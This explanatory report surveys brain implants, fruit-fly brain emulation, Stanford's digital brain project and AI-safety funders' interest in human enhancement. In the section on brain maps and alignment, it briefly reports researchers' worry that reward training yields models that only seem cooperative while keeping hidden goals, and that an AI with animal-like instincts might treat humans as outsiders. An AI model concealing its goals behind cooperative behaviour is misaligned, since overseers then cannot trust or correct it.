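Synchron, which puts its electrodes in a vein, finished a six-patient US trial in 2024. Doctors placed the device in about 20 minutes, and in the following year no patient died or suffered lasting disability because of it. The US trial and Synchron's four-person Australian trial included ten patients in total, too few to rule out a serious complication that affects one in five patients. Synchron had hoped to start a pivotal trial in 2026, but Neuralink got permission for one first.

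Precision took a shorter route to market. In 2025 the FDA cleared the company's thin film of electrodes to sit on the brain's surface for up to 30 days, so hospitals can use it to map a patient's brain around the time of surgery. Precision has compiled recordings from 70 patients into an atlas of brain activity. Most early implant trials have had fewer than ten participants. A larger collection could show which signals are similar across people and so help companies make decoders that need less calibration. But brief recordings cannot show whether a permanent implant will keep working for years.

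Science Corporation has the best clinical evidence of these companies, although its device goes in the eye rather than the brain. PRIMA is a chip two millimetres wide that surgeons place under the retina in people with advanced macular degeneration, which destroys central vision. A camera on a pair of glasses sends the scene to the chip as infrared light. The chip turns the light into small electric currents, which activate retinal cells that still work.

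*The New England Journal of Medicine* published the results of a European trial of PRIMA in October 2025. Of the 38 participants, 32 completed the year, and 26 of those could read at least two more lines on an eye chart (81% of those who finished and 68% of everyone who joined). Part of the benefit comes from the glasses, which can magnify the image. Nineteen participants had a total of 26 serious adverse events. Most occurred soon after surgery, and nearly all of those cleared up within two months.

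### China approves an implant for sale

In March 2026 China's medical regulator approved NEO, the first permanent implant of this kind to be approved for sale anywhere. The company Neuracle developed it with Tsinghua University for people whose hands are paralysed by a spinal cord injury. It has only eight electrodes, which rest on the dura, the tough membrane around the brain. When the patient tries to grasp something, the system detects the attempt and inflates a glove that closes the hand.

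NEO reached patients sooner partly because it attempts much less than Neuralink's implant and because electrodes outside the dura do not damage brain tissue.

StairMed, a company in Shanghai, takes an approach closer to Neuralink's, with flexible electrodes inside the cortex. In 2025 its first trial participant, a man who had lost all four limbs in an electrical accident, learned within weeks to play chess and racing games. In Beijing, NeuCyber NeuroTech has tested a 128-electrode device that also sits on the dura.

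虎嗅网 argues that Chinese developers of speech implants still need to publish reproducible data and agree on tests suited to Chinese. A Mandarin decoder has to recognise tone as well as sounds, since a syllable's meaning can change with its tone. An error rate measured in English is therefore a poor guide to how well the same system would work in Chinese.

### Merge Labs and Altman's essay

In *The Merge*, a December 2017 blog post, Sam Altman described his hopes for joining people and machines. He thought the merge had already begun, because phones and social media were influencing what people did and felt. He said it might continue through electrodes in the brain or simply through close friendship with a chatbot.

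Altman argued that some form of merge between humans and AI was probably the best outcome available. He thought they would come into conflict if they were separate species that both wanted to be dominant, so he wanted them on the same team. The alternative he described was people being "the biological bootloader for digital intelligence". A bootloader is the small program that starts a computer and then hands over control.

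In January 2026 Altman and five others launched Merge Labs with a seed round of $252 million. OpenAI, which Altman runs, was the largest investor. His co-founders were:

- Alex Blania and Sandro Herbig of Tools for Humanity, an identity-verification company that Altman also helped to start
- Tyson Aflalo and Sumner Norman of Forest Neurotech, a focused research organization that works on ultrasound devices for the brain
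- Mikhail Shapiro, a bioengineer at the California Institute of Technology

Merge Labs wants to avoid putting electrodes in brain tissue. It plans to connect with neurons through molecules and to send and receive information with methods such as ultrasound, which can reach much deeper into the brain than electrodes on its surface.

Ultrasound can already detect brain activity indirectly. Active neurons need more oxygen, so nearby vessels carry more blood, and the moving blood changes the echoes. The change arrives a second or more after the neurons fire and combines the activity of many cells. It can show which area is active, but it is too slow and blurred for rapid speech or typing. The skull also weakens and distorts the sound, so the clearest images require a window in the bone or a device placed beneath it.

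Molecules might provide a faster and more precise signal. Shapiro's laboratory has worked with gas vesicles, tiny air-filled protein shells that some microbes use to float. The shells reflect ultrasound strongly, and scientists can alter them so the echo changes with the chemistry inside a cell. If neurons made these shells, an ultrasound device might detect when particular groups of them were active.

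Neurons would first need the genes for the new proteins. A person could avoid electrodes in the brain but would probably need gene therapy there instead, which doctors cannot easily reverse. This might be reasonable for someone with a serious illness, but for a healthy person it could be harder to justify than implanting a device that surgeons can later remove.

Merge Labs says it aims to bridge biological and artificial intelligence to "maximize human ability, agency, and experience". It hopes to restore lost abilities and expand what people can do with advanced AI. OpenAI said it invested to give people a more natural way to use AI, and that it would work with Merge on AI models for the research. Neither company presents the work mainly as AI safety.

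Altman's essay connects Merge to AI risk. He wanted people and AI to merge before they became rivals, but his company, OpenAI, is trying to build AGI quickly while Merge is still doing early research. If AGI arrives before Merge's technology is ready, Merge will have come too late for that purpose, though it might still help people use the AI.

### The money since 2024

Investors have put far more into these companies since 2024 than they had before. The earlier figures in this table come from the PL Neuro index, which covers only part of the industry's funding, and the recent column leaves out smaller rounds:

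| Company | Up to 2023, in millions of dollars | Main rounds since 2024, in millions of dollars |
|---|---|---|
| Neuralink | 594.5 | 650 |
| Science | 47.3 | 230 and 400 |
| Merge Labs | Not yet founded | 252 |
| Precision | 53 | 250 |
| Synchron | 125 | 200 |

The recent rounds total almost $2 billion. The four older companies raised $1.73 billion of that, about twice the $820 million the index recorded for them up to 2023. Neuralink raised its $650 million in 2025 from investors including Sequoia Capital, Founders Fund and the Qatar Investment Authority, which also invested in Synchron.

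Neuralink no longer has the huge funding lead it had in 2023. Science Corporation has raised nearly as much since then, helped by a product with strong trial results. Merge Labs raised more in its first round than Synchron did in its largest, despite having no comparable record of treating patients. Its investors backed it because of the founders' reputations and a very ambitious idea.

### Restoring abilities and improving thought

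All of Neuralink's human trials are for people with an impairment. Neuralink's *Clinical Trials* lists two active studies, one on controlling devices and one on speech, and a planned study on restoring vision. The companies measure clicks, words, letters read on an eye chart and harm from surgery. None of these trials tests whether an implant makes someone better at reasoning, learning or solving problems.

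The brain implants tested so far would give a healthy person almost no benefit. The best implant users control a cursor about as fast as someone with a mouse. Neuralink's speech result is roughly half the 140 words a minute that the company calls conversational speed, which most people can reach by talking.

Restoring someone's ability to communicate can still increase the amount of useful thinking in the world. Sebastian can study medicine, and the UC Davis participant can work full-time. A scientist with ALS might be able to keep working for years. In those cases the implant lets people do work they are already capable of, without making them more capable than they were before the illness.

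A faster interface might eventually help healthy people if Musk is right about bandwidth. But even a perfect implant would save at most two minutes for someone who spends an hour finding the right idea and two minutes typing it.

Researchers could test enhancement directly by giving volunteers difficult problems to solve under three conditions: with an AI connected through the implant, with the same AI on an ordinary computer, and with no AI. If volunteers did equally well with the implant and the ordinary computer, any improvement over working without AI would be due to the AI rather than the implant. The comparison with an ordinary computer is essential because AI models can already help people solve problems without surgery.

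Sending useful information into the brain is even harder than reading from it. PRIMA works because scientists know roughly how the retina represents an image, and Neuralink's planned vision implant can draw on decades of research into the visual cortex. Scientists have no similar understanding of which signals would help someone think of better ideas.

Several of the companies nevertheless intend to go beyond medicine. Neuralink says its ultimate goal is an input and output platform that can connect with "every aspect of the human brain". Contrary Research reports that the company plans to explore voluntary implants for cognitive or physical enhancement once it has shown that its implants are consistently safe in patients. Paradromics' *Platform* promises to restore lost abilities now and later expand what people can do, including by connecting them directly to AI.

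Matt Angle, who runs Paradromics, calls its implant "the world's most sophisticated conduit between human intention and AI" and expects users to query and control AI models more effectively through it. Data from his first patient contain distinct patterns for attempted speech and for imagined speech, which is words said silently to oneself. If a decoder could use imagined speech, people might give an AI instructions without the effort of trying to talk, but the decoder would also have to avoid decoding private thoughts.

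## 2024–2026: Groups that try to run a mapped brain on a computer

A connectome shows which neurons connect, but running one on a computer also requires rules for how each neuron behaves. In 2024 Philip Shiu of the University of California, Berkeley, and colleagues added such rules to the map of the fruit fly's brain. Shiu later joined Eon Systems, a San Francisco startup. In March 2026 the company announced that it had "uploaded a fruit fly", a claim that many neuroscientists disputed.

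### From a wiring map to a simulation

Shiu's team modeled every neuron as a leaky integrate-and-fire unit. Signals from other neurons raise or lower its voltage, which leaks back to a resting level when the signals stop. If the voltage reaches a threshold, the neuron fires and the voltage resets.

In *A Drosophila computational brain model reveals sensorimotor processing* (Shiu, Sterne and colleagues, 2024), two equations describe each neuron:

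dv/dt = (g − (v − v₀)) ÷ T

dg/dt = −g ÷ τ

Here v is the neuron's voltage, v₀ is its resting voltage and g is the input it is receiving. The first equation moves the voltage towards v₀ + g, with a time constant T of 20 milliseconds. The second makes the input fade, with a time constant τ of 5 milliseconds. When a connected neuron fires, g jumps by the weight of the connection:

w = sign × number of synapses × 0.275 millivolts

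The number of synapses comes from the connectome. The sign depends on the neuron's transmitter, the chemical it releases. Software predicts the transmitter from the electron-microscope images. Neurons that release acetylcholine get a plus sign because they excite other neurons, while those that release GABA or glutamate get a minus sign because they usually inhibit other neurons. About 7% of neurons release dopamine, serotonin or octopamine, and the model simply counts them as excitatory.

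A neuron in the model rests at −52 millivolts and fires at −45, so its voltage must rise by 7 millivolts to fire. If another neuron excites it through 100 synapses, one spike from that neuron raises the synaptic input, g, by 27.5 millivolts, but g fades so quickly that the voltage rises by only about 4.3. A second spike 10 milliseconds later would take the voltage past the threshold.

All the neurons share the same threshold and time constants, which the team took from earlier fly research. The team tuned only the 0.275 value, setting it so that a feeding neuron responded strongly to sugar.

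### What the fly model predicted

The model from Shiu's team contained 127,400 neurons. The team made chosen sensory neurons fire and recorded which other neurons responded. An earlier model, described in *A Single-Cell Level and Connectome-Derived Computational Model of the Drosophila Brain*, had 20,089 neurons and simulated the brain at rest.

The team's main test of the model was feeding. A hungry fly that tastes sugar extends its proboscis, the tube it eats with, and a motor neuron called MN9 lifts the largest segment. When the team activated the model's sugar-sensing neurons, MN9 fired in every run, but it fired in only 1 of 100 runs after they randomly shuffled the connection weights. The response therefore depended on the fly's real wiring, although the team had used the same pathway to tune the model.

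The researchers then compared the model with living flies, using light to switch on 106 types of neuron one at a time. The model predicted that 11 types would make a fly lift its proboscis, and 10 of them did. Four of the other 95 types also did. The model was right about 101 of the 106 types, or 95%.

That percentage overstates the model's skill, because only 14 of the types had any effect. Predicting "no effect" for every type would have been right 87% of the time. More impressively, 10 of the model's 11 positive predictions were correct.

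The model also made surprising predictions that proved correct. Researchers had thought that taste neurons called Ir94e attracted flies to mildly salty food. The model predicted that these neurons would discourage feeding, but not enough to stop a fly from responding to strong sugar. Experiments confirmed both predictions. Two groups of touch-sensing neurons in the antennae connect directly to a neuron that triggers grooming, one through 103 synapses and the other through 78. The model correctly predicted that only the first group would strongly activate it.

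Of 164 predictions, 91% agreed with experiments. The figure falls to 84% without the 106 neuron types tested with light, for which "no effect" was usually the right answer. Changing the tuned number by 30% in either direction lowered overall accuracy only to 85–88%, so the result did not depend on one particular value.

Some of the mistakes came from the model's simplifications. Its neurons never fire without input, so inhibiting an inactive neuron has no effect. This probably explains why it missed a cell type that seems to promote feeding by silencing another inhibitory neuron. It was also wrong about a cell type that seems to use neuropeptides, signalling molecules that the model leaves out. The results also depended on which neurotransmitters the team assumed to be inhibitory. When the team treated glutamate as excitatory instead, bitter tastes no longer suppressed feeding in the model.

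### Eon Systems

Alex Wissner-Gross co-founded Eon, and Michael Andregg is its chief executive. According to Untapped Ventures, an investor in Eon, the company raised a $3.5 million seed round led by Protocol Labs and aimed to emulate a complete mouse brain within two years. Eon's chief scientific officer, Aurelia Song, also runs Nectome, a company that studies how brains physically store memories.

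Eon's seed round is very small for that goal. E11 Bio's target cost for mapping a mouse brain, only one part of emulating it, is $100 million, almost 30 times as much. The investor's announcement also wrongly described an existing map as covering a mouse brain of about 75 million neurons. This was probably the MICrONS map, which covers one cubic millimetre.

Eon connects its work to AI and, by its own account, is taking a human-first route. Its home page is titled *Brain emulation so humans can flourish in a world with superintelligence*. In *We've Uploaded a Fruit Fly*, Andregg (2026) objected to a future in which a few laboratories build opaque AI systems and everyone else hopes they are aligned. Andregg wants people to be able to live as uploads that think fast enough to keep up with AI and are "aligned, with your values, memories, relationships, and moral intuitions".

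Andregg also hopes to discover the "intelligence algorithms" that evolution produced. That aim could conflict with the first. Some people who fear AGI oppose emulation research because AI developers might use such discoveries.

### The March 2026 demonstration

Eon's video showed a virtual fly walking towards food, stopping to clean dust off its antennae and then eating. Next to it, a display of flickering dots represented activity in the fly's brain. Two days after Andregg's announcement, the company explained the system in *How the Eon Team Produced a Virtual Embodied Fly* (Eon Systems, 2026). It repeats four steps every 15 milliseconds:

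1. Events in the virtual world activate sensory neurons. For example, food activates taste neurons and dust activates touch neurons in the antennae.
2. The brain model calculates how activity spreads through about 140,000 neurons.
3. Software reads a few output neurons and turns their activity into commands such as "turn" or "groom".
4. The simulated body carries out the commands, which changes what the fly senses next.

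Most of the parts already existed:

| Part | Where it came from | What it did |
|---|---|---|
| Wiring map | FlyWire consortium | Supplied the connections and synapse counts |
| Brain model | Shiu and colleagues | Turned taste and touch into activity in output neurons |
| Vision model | Other researchers, 2024 | Sent visual activity to the brain model, with little effect on behaviour |
| Body, called NeuroMechFly | Other researchers, 2024 | Simulated 87 joints and the forces on them |
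| Walking controller | NeuroMechFly, slightly modified by Eon | Moved the legs |
| Links between brain and body | Eon | Matched output neurons to commands |

The brain model activated one type of neuron to go forward and two others to steer. A controller already trained to imitate a walking fly, not the brain model, generated the leg movements. Grooming worked in a similar way. Eon Systems compares these output neurons to a car's steering wheel, accelerator and brake.

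In a real fly, more than 1,000 neurons carry commands down from the brain, and Eon used only a handful of them. According to *No, we haven’t uploaded a fly yet*, about 15,000 neurons in the nerve cord then turn the commands into coordinated movement. Eon's system left out the nerve cord because the FlyWire map does not include it.

The essay also points out that a short script could have produced a very similar video by making the body groom when dusty, eat when it tasted sugar and otherwise walk. The brain model may have been doing something more interesting, but viewers could not tell from the fly's movements.

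### What the 91% measures

Andregg wrote that the uploaded fly had "91% behavior accuracy". The number comes from the 164 predictions in the 2024 study, which used a brain model without a body. Many were about whether a type of neuron would respond to a taste or affect feeding. None were about how closely a virtual fly's walking, searching or grooming matched a real fly's.

Wissner-Gross wrote in the original post, reproduced in Human Progress' *The First Multi-Behavior Brain Upload*, that the earlier model predicted motor behaviour with 95% accuracy. This figure appears to be the result from the 106 neuron types. Eon's technical account gives no accuracy figure for the fly in the video.

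### Neuroscientists' objections and Eon's replies

Eon's fly cannot learn or form long-term memories, as Andregg acknowledged. It also has no hormones and almost no internal state, whereas a real fly responds differently to sugar when it is full. Eon listed both limitations in its technical account.

The model also gives every synapse the same strength and every neuron the same electrical properties, because a connectome does not record these values, as Mineault notes in *Are flies playing Beat Saber?* (2026).

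Andregg was encouraged that a model with such simple neurons could predict behaviour. To him, this meant that the wiring must contain much of the important information, and that a full emulation might need less biological detail than people feared. The experiments with shuffled weights support this for feeding. But feeding and grooming rely on short, well-studied pathways from a sense organ to a muscle. John Tuthill, a neuroscientist at the University of Washington, noted in The Transmitter's *Connectomics 2.0* that most connectome models had predicted simple functions that scientists already understood from recordings. Such results are weak evidence that the same method would reproduce memory or planning.

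Another problem is that realistic walking is poor evidence that a model contains the right brain. Bing Brunton, also at the University of Washington, demonstrated this by connecting a model of a roundworm's nervous system to a virtual fly's body. Her team trained a separate neural network to translate the activity of the worm's motor neurons into movements of the fly's legs. The Transmitter's *‘Digital sphinx’ raises questions about connectome models* reports that the fly walked, even though worms have no legs.

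Srinivas Turaga of the Janelia research campus said that even a random network might make Eon's fly walk. According to the article, Eon used the same kind of training as Brunton, but Eon says it chose the links between brain and body by hand. Turaga's objection still applies, because Eon's walking controller could already produce realistic steps. Eon could test the objection by putting a shuffled connectome in the virtual body and checking whether the fly still found food and groomed at the right times. Shiu's team made a similar comparison for the brain alone, but Eon has not published one for the embodied fly.

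Shiu, now Eon's head of engineering, partly agreed with the critics. He told The Transmitter that the system was not a full copy of a fly and that he might prefer to call it "a digital twin or an embodied model". Andregg defended calling it an upload, arguing that there are different levels of uploading. *No, we haven't uploaded a fly yet* replies that, by this standard, Shiu's 2024 model and any other model that uses a wiring map would also be partial uploads.

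The critics have the better argument about the word "uploaded". Eon had connected a simplified brain model to a body that could already walk, but most people would take "we've uploaded a fruit fly" to mean that the company had copied a particular animal, with its behaviour and memories. The work is useful engineering, and Eon's technical account describes its limits fairly, but far more people saw the announcement and video than read that account.

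Eon plans to scan an animal's brain and body together, which would let it trace the real connections to the muscles. The male fly map released in September 2026 already includes the nerve cord. Within days of its release, hobbyists posted videos of virtual flies playing computer games. Mineault examined several of these projects and found that most did not run a complete loop from sensation to movement. The fly that played the rhythm game *Beat Saber* had been trained heavily on a single song and made little use of visual input.

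### The Stanford Digital Brain Project

Stanford University launched its Digital Brain Project on 2 November 2026. The university plans to build an AI model that predicts activity in the human brain, without mapping any neurons. The venture capitalist Mark Stevens and his wife, Mary, and the philanthropist Clara Wu Tsai are funding the work. Stanford has not disclosed the amount.

The Transmitter's *Stanford initiative aims to build digital twin of human* (2026) reports that researchers plan to collect about 14,000 hours of brain scans from roughly 100 people over five years. As of 11 November, they were still waiting for ethics approval to recruit participants (Chan, 2026, *University launches project to develop predictive models of the brain*).

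Each participant will have two kinds of scan. Functional MRI tracks changes in blood oxygen and can locate brain activity to about a millimetre, but blood responds slowly. A wearable helmet measures the magnetic fields that active neurons produce, and can track activity by the millisecond but locate it only roughly. In the first experiments, the scanners will record participants' brain activity as they watch and listen to natural scenes, then describe and remember them.

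The researchers will train a neural network to predict the scans and people's responses. They hope it could eventually suggest where to stimulate a patient's brain to move it towards a healthy state. Wu Tsai Neurosciences Institute's *Stanford Digital Brain Project* (2026) also proposes that a model that must match both kinds of scan might infer activity in finer detail than either scanner can detect.

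The proposal is speculative. A cubic millimetre of human cortex contains roughly 16,000 neurons, and many different patterns among them could produce the same scan. To check such fine detail, the researchers would need recordings from electrodes inside human brains.

Even if the model predicts scans very well, it will not be an emulation of anyone, because it will learn from many people at once and will not contain any one person's wiring or memories. The project's stated aims are brain research and better treatment, with no mention of AI safety. Stanford researchers had already trained a similar "digital twin" of part of the mouse's visual cortex, and one of them, Andreas Tolias, said in Stanford Medicine (2025) that he expected scientists would eventually do the same for at least parts of the human brain.

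### What a mouse emulation still lacks

*State of Brain Emulation Report 2025*, funded by the Fieldcrest Foundation, estimated that fewer than 500 people worldwide were working directly on brain emulation. Including people doing related work in neuroscience, hardware and software, the total was probably under 5,000. The Carboncopies Foundation, a nonprofit in this field, researches whole brain emulation and teaches people about it, according to its newsletter, *Carboncopies Connect* (2025).

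Shiu co-wrote the report with four others. The report distinguishes emulation from simulation, and by that distinction the walking in Eon's demonstration was a simulation, because a trained controller produced it instead of a nerve cord.

Zanichelli and colleagues found these gaps in the data that a mouse emulation would need:

- **Activity.** The largest recordings in mice covered about one million neurons in the cortex, or 1.4% of the 70 million in the brain. They used calcium imaging, which detects a slow chemical change that follows firing. Voltage imaging can detect individual spikes, but the largest recordings in any animal reached only tens of thousands of neurons.
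- **Wiring and activity from the same animal.** Such datasets are still rare, so modellers often have to guess how neurons in one mouse behave from recordings of another.
- **Molecules.** Most connectomes lack data on each cell's receptors and ion channels.
- **Cause and effect.** Different settings in a model can often reproduce the same recording. To find the right ones, researchers need to switch neurons on or off in a living animal and see what changes.

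Computing power is a smaller problem. Researchers have already used large clusters of AI chips to simulate networks of very simple neurons, with the networks approaching the size of a human brain. Those simulations show that computers can handle a network that large, but not that it behaves like a brain. For detailed models of mammal brains, the main hardware limits are memory and how fast chips can exchange data.

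The report recommends emulating small animals first and measuring their wiring, activity and molecules in as much detail as possible. Researchers could then remove details from a working model to learn which ones matter before paying to measure them in a mouse. For animals with fewer than a million neurons, such as flies and small fish, Zanichelli and colleagues think this might be possible within a decade for at most a few hundred million dollars.

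In September 2026 Google Research announced Fish Fire&Wire, a preliminary dataset that combines activity from across the brain of one larval zebrafish with a map of the same brain's wiring. Modellers can use it to build a simulation from the fish's connections and then check whether the simulated neurons fire as the real ones did.

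## 2023–2026: AI safety researchers and funders turn to human enhancement

A few people who had worked on or funded AI safety began putting time and money into making humans more capable. In 2023, the founders of Bootstrap Bio argued for gene editing as a way to do this, but their company ran out of money. Tsvi Benson-Tilsen, who writes online as TsviBT, gave up alignment research to promote genetic enhancement full-time.

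### From alignment research to the Berkeley Genomics Project

Benson-Tilsen is a mathematician who spent seven years at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that Eliezer Yudkowsky co-founded to study how to keep advanced AI from harming people. According to Mother Jones, he concluded that he was not smart enough to solve the problem and that probably nobody alive was. *Inside Silicon Valley's Growing Obsession With Having Smarter Babies* (Elinson, 2025) quotes him on enhancement: "My intuition is it's one of our best hopes."

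In late 2024 he founded the Berkeley Genomics Project, which has no connection to the University of California, Berkeley. His co-founder, Rachel Reid, concentrates on its events. The reasoning behind the project appears in the Berkeley Genomics Project's *accelerating strong human germline genomic engineering to make lots of geniuses*, an appeal for donations on the crowdfunding site Manifund:

1. Alignment is probably far too hard for the people now working on it, so AGI has to be delayed.
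2. A delay will help only if humanity becomes able to solve the problem in the meantime.
3. More intelligent people would have a better chance of solving it.
4. Germline engineering is the only powerful way to raise intelligence that is both likely to work and likely to be ready soon.

The project works on genetics because of the fourth step, and "soon" here means decades. Benson-Tilsen also expects the technology to prevent a great deal of disease, and he thinks this gives even people who don't worry about AI a strong reason to develop it.

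The Berkeley Genomics Project does not run a laboratory. In a second appeal, it says it cannot speed up large fields such as DNA sequencing and gene editing. It focuses on techniques that might follow them, which academics seldom discuss because they are speculative and controversial. Benson-Tilsen wrote a book-length survey of possible methods and a visual roadmap of how they fit together. He and Reid also try to bring scientists, entrepreneurs and funders together. More than 100 people came to their first Reproductive Frontiers Summit in June 2025, and they planned another for June 2026.

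Their main technical interest since then has been chromosome selection. Embryo selection means accepting or rejecting a whole embryo, with its good and bad chromosomes together. Chromosome selection would instead combine each parent's better-scoring copy of every chromosome in one embryo. With a score as accurate as Herasight's, the expected gain would be about 22 IQ points, twice the gain from choosing the best of 100 embryos. The technique is still hypothetical. The project's first report on it covers ways to identify chromosomes, because a laboratory would need to know which copy of a chromosome it had without destroying that chromosome.

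The project has a small budget. By about January 2026, Benson-Tilsen had received 24 donations through Manifund worth $106,502, including one of $75,000, and had withdrawn about $27,000. Donors can also give through another organisation, so the total may be higher. The money is for his salary, research contractors and events. When he wrote the appeal, he was living on his savings.

One donor, Rafe Kennedy, gave $7,000 and explained why. Kennedy guessed that the plan would roughly halve the risk of human extinction if it worked and the enhanced children grew up in time. But Kennedy suspected that John von Neumann, who was probably cleverer than any founder of the AI safety field, would have helped build more powerful AI. Slightly smarter people might do the same. Kennedy also wanted a way to avoid creating unusually cruel or domineering people, but had heard that genetic predictions of personality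 are poor.

Mother Jones asked Benson-Tilsen what would stop billionaire investors from taking over the technology for their own purposes. He admitted he had no great answer.

### Jaan Tallinn's $2–4 million round

The Survival and Flourishing Fund's 2026 round for human self-enhancement and empowerment (HSEE) had a budget of $2–4 million from Jaan Tallinn, one of the best-known donors to AI safety. In its announcement, the fund warned that AI could replace the human species entirely if humanity is not careful, and invited technical research on enhancement and philosophical research on how people should use it.

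Applications were due by 8 July. Each first needed a Speculation Grant, a quick award from someone Tallinn or one of the fund's advisers trusts. This requirement excludes few applications, since more than 95% of those evaluated in past rounds received such a grant.

A group of recommenders then reviews the applications. According to the Survival and Flourishing Fund's *SFF-2024 S-Process Recommendations Announcement* (2024), they and the funder estimate the marginal utility of a grant to each organisation, or the value of giving it a little more money. For example, a laboratory's first $200,000 might buy an essential machine, while the next $200,000 would pay for a less important experiment, so a recommender could strongly support the first amount and oppose the second. The process combines these estimates into a recommended sum for each applicant.

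Benson-Tilsen is one of the HSEE recommenders, so his preferences matter, but he cannot approve a grant alone. Writing as TsviBT in April 2026, he said he wanted projects that could eventually let people become "world-class geniuses", and was much less interested in small gains. Today's embryo selection would not meet that standard. He also wanted better tests of whether an intervention makes people more intelligent, instead of merely more alert or more practised at the test. He was interested in brain interfaces but did not know how to speed up their development.

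Both companies and charities could apply, but the Survival and Flourishing Fund normally requires grantees to openly release any intellectual property that results from the funded work. That requirement would be awkward for a company like Herasight, whose product relies on a proprietary formula.

The fund planned to announce its recommendations by the end of November 2026 and pay the money by the end of March 2027. It is unclear which projects the round has funded.

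The budget is large compared with the Berkeley Genomics Project's donations and small compared with almost anything else in this field:

| Funding | Amount |
|---|---|
| Berkeley Genomics Project, donations on Manifund | $0.107 million |
| HSEE round, 2026 | $2–4 million |
| All of the fund's 2026 rounds | $20–40 million |
| Neuralink's 2025 investment round | $650 million |

Human enhancement gets about a tenth of the fund's planned 2026 spending, the same as climate change and animal welfare, the year's two other special themes. Neuralink's round was more than 160 times the fund's highest estimate for its HSEE spending. The fund could end up spending more than it planned, as it often has before. In 2024, for example, its main round came to $19.86 million, compared with an estimate of $5–15 million.

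Even Tallinn's whole programme is small compared with investment in brain implants. The Survival and Flourishing Fund's rounds from late 2019 to 2025 total about $146 million, based on the totals in its *SFF Grant & Application Announcements* and the $34.92 million it expected to distribute in 2025. Merge Labs raised $252 million in its first round.

The Survival and Flourishing Fund also relies on some of the same people as MIRI. Its *SFF-2025 S-Process Recommendations Announcement* (2025) lists Nate Soares and Malo Bourgon, who both help run MIRI, among that year's twelve recommenders. The interest in enhancement therefore comes partly from a small group of people who know each other and are already pessimistic about alignment.

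### What brain maps might teach AI developers

Adam Marblestone, who runs Convergent Research, and Andrew Payne, who runs E11 Bio, hope to learn how brains produce cooperative behaviour and use that knowledge to build safer AI. Their plan does not require copying a person's mind or making people more intelligent.

They set it out in August 2025 in *Mapping the Brain for Alignment*, an essay published by the Institute for Progress (IFP), an American think tank. The essay draws on the work of Steven Byrnes, an AI safety researcher who divides the brain into a learning subsystem and a steering subsystem. As Asterisk's *The Sweet Lesson of Neuroscience* explains, the learning subsystem picks up knowledge and skills during life, much as an artificial neural network does. The steering subsystem is mostly hardwired and provides the goals and rewards that determine what the learning subsystem learns.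 A young animal has to learn where to find food, for example, but not that eating when hungry feels good.

AI developers also use rewards. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, people rate a model's answers, and training makes highly rated answers more likely. Marblestone and Payne worry that this changes how a model behaves without changing its hidden goals. They compare the result to a sociopath who has learned to seem cooperative but cares about no one.

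Mammals have several reward systems deep in the brain, which sometimes compete. These systems encourage bonding, parenting and play, and Marblestone and Payne think their variety helps keep any one impulse under control. No one has mapped all the reward circuits of any mammal. Existing maps of mouse and human tissue mostly cover pieces of cortex, not the deeper regions that contain these circuits.

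Marblestone and Payne therefore asked Congress for $150 million over five years to map five brains:

- A male and a female mouse.
- A prairie vole, which forms monogamous pairs.
- A tree shrew, which is more closely related to primates and strongly territorial.
- A naked mole-rat, which lives in a highly cooperative colony.

Researchers would look for circuits that all five animals share and for differences that might explain their social behaviour. AI developers could then try to design rewards that work in a similar way.

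Several steps in this plan are untested:

1. **Making the maps.** The budget works out at $30 million a brain, less than a third of E11 Bio's own $100 million target for a mouse. The first-year goal is to image ten cubic millimetres, a thousand times the volume of E11 Bio's pilot. A complete mouse map would follow only a year later.
2. **Understanding them.** Social behaviour also depends on hormones and other signalling molecules that a wiring diagram leaves out. The project would label the main neurotransmitters and cell types, which should help. Researchers would still need experiments on living animals to learn what each circuit does.
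3. **Turning a circuit into a reward for AI.** A vole's reward system responds to smells, touch and the presence of a mate. Nobody knows what should replace those signals in a language model.
4. **Making the AI safer.** Training might find ways to exploit a reward modelled on a mammal's, as it does with other rewards.

The final step is the most doubtful. Social instincts help many animals cooperate within a group, but they don't prevent cruelty to outsiders. Naked mole-rats, for example, help their own colony and often attack strangers. An AI with similar instincts might treat humans as outsiders.

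Other neuroscientists share the general hope. In *NeuroAI for AI Safety* (2024), Mineault, Zanichelli and colleagues point out that humans are the only known agents with general intelligence and usually cope well with unfamiliar situations. The paper's fourteen authors include Marblestone, Payne and Andreas Tolias of Stanford. The Amaranth Foundation, a charity that funds longevity research and neuroscience, released the paper as a roadmap covering seven ways neuroscience might help with AI safety and the obstacles to each.

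According to an article in The Transmitter, scientists know little about many of the abilities that matter most for AI safety, such as how the brain balances competing rewards or models other people's minds in order to cooperate with them. This is a good reason to do the research, but it also makes it hard to know whether the answers would help AI developers.

### The case against emulation research

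Benson-Tilsen thinks that research on whole brain emulation is harmful by default, because AI developers could use a partial understanding of how brains learn long before anyone could copy a person. They might then build a more powerful AI without the human values that made emulation attractive. He also expects emulation to take longer than genetic enhancement. In the HSEE round, he would not want to support an emulation project unless someone changed his mind about its safety.

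The history of brain mapping gives this worry some support. The US intelligence research agency that funded the MICrONS map of mouse cortex wanted to improve machine learning, and it named the programme Machine Intelligence from Cortical Networks. Eon Systems also hopes to discover the algorithms behind intelligence.

Supporters of the neuroscience roadmap reply that the work should help safety more than it helps AI become powerful. A summary on the forum LessWrong, also titled *NeuroAI for AI safety*, calls it "a differential path" for this reason. Reward circuits are a promising target because they affect what an animal wants. Knowing how mammals come to care about their young might help developers choose a model's goals without making the model much more capable.

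But the two kinds of knowledge may be hard to separate. On the *Dwarkesh Podcast*, Adam Marblestone suggests that reward functions are also the brain's "secret sauce" and help explain how people learn so much from so little experience. If he is right, the same discovery could make AI both safer and much better at learning. The plan for the five brain maps would also publish the data and give every AI laboratory a tool for exploring it. This would help safety researchers, but nobody could then keep a dangerous discovery from AI developers.

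Another reply is that AI developers have made fast progress without detailed brain maps, so the maps may add little to the danger. This is reasonable, but it also weakens the case for emulation, because if AGI arrives before scientists understand even a mouse brain, emulation research will have done little harm and no good. The danger is greatest if AI progress stalls for lack of a new idea and neuroscience then supplies one. Benson-Tilsen thinks such a stall is quite possible, which helps explain why he is more worried than people who expect AGI within a few years.

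### The timing objection

A child born from an embryo transferred in December 2026 would turn 22 in 2049. A commenter on Benson-Tilsen's essay *New cause area* estimated that an enhanced child would need at least 20 to 25 years to become an active researcher, and called this delay the biggest problem with the essay's plan. Benson-Tilsen agrees that reprogenetics is "almost totally useless" if AGI arrives within 15 years. He says several potential funders have turned him down because they expect AGI too soon.

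The delay is longer than two decades because the stronger methods Benson-Tilsen wants do not yet exist. If scientists needed another ten years to make them safe, the first children born using them would turn 22 in about 2059.

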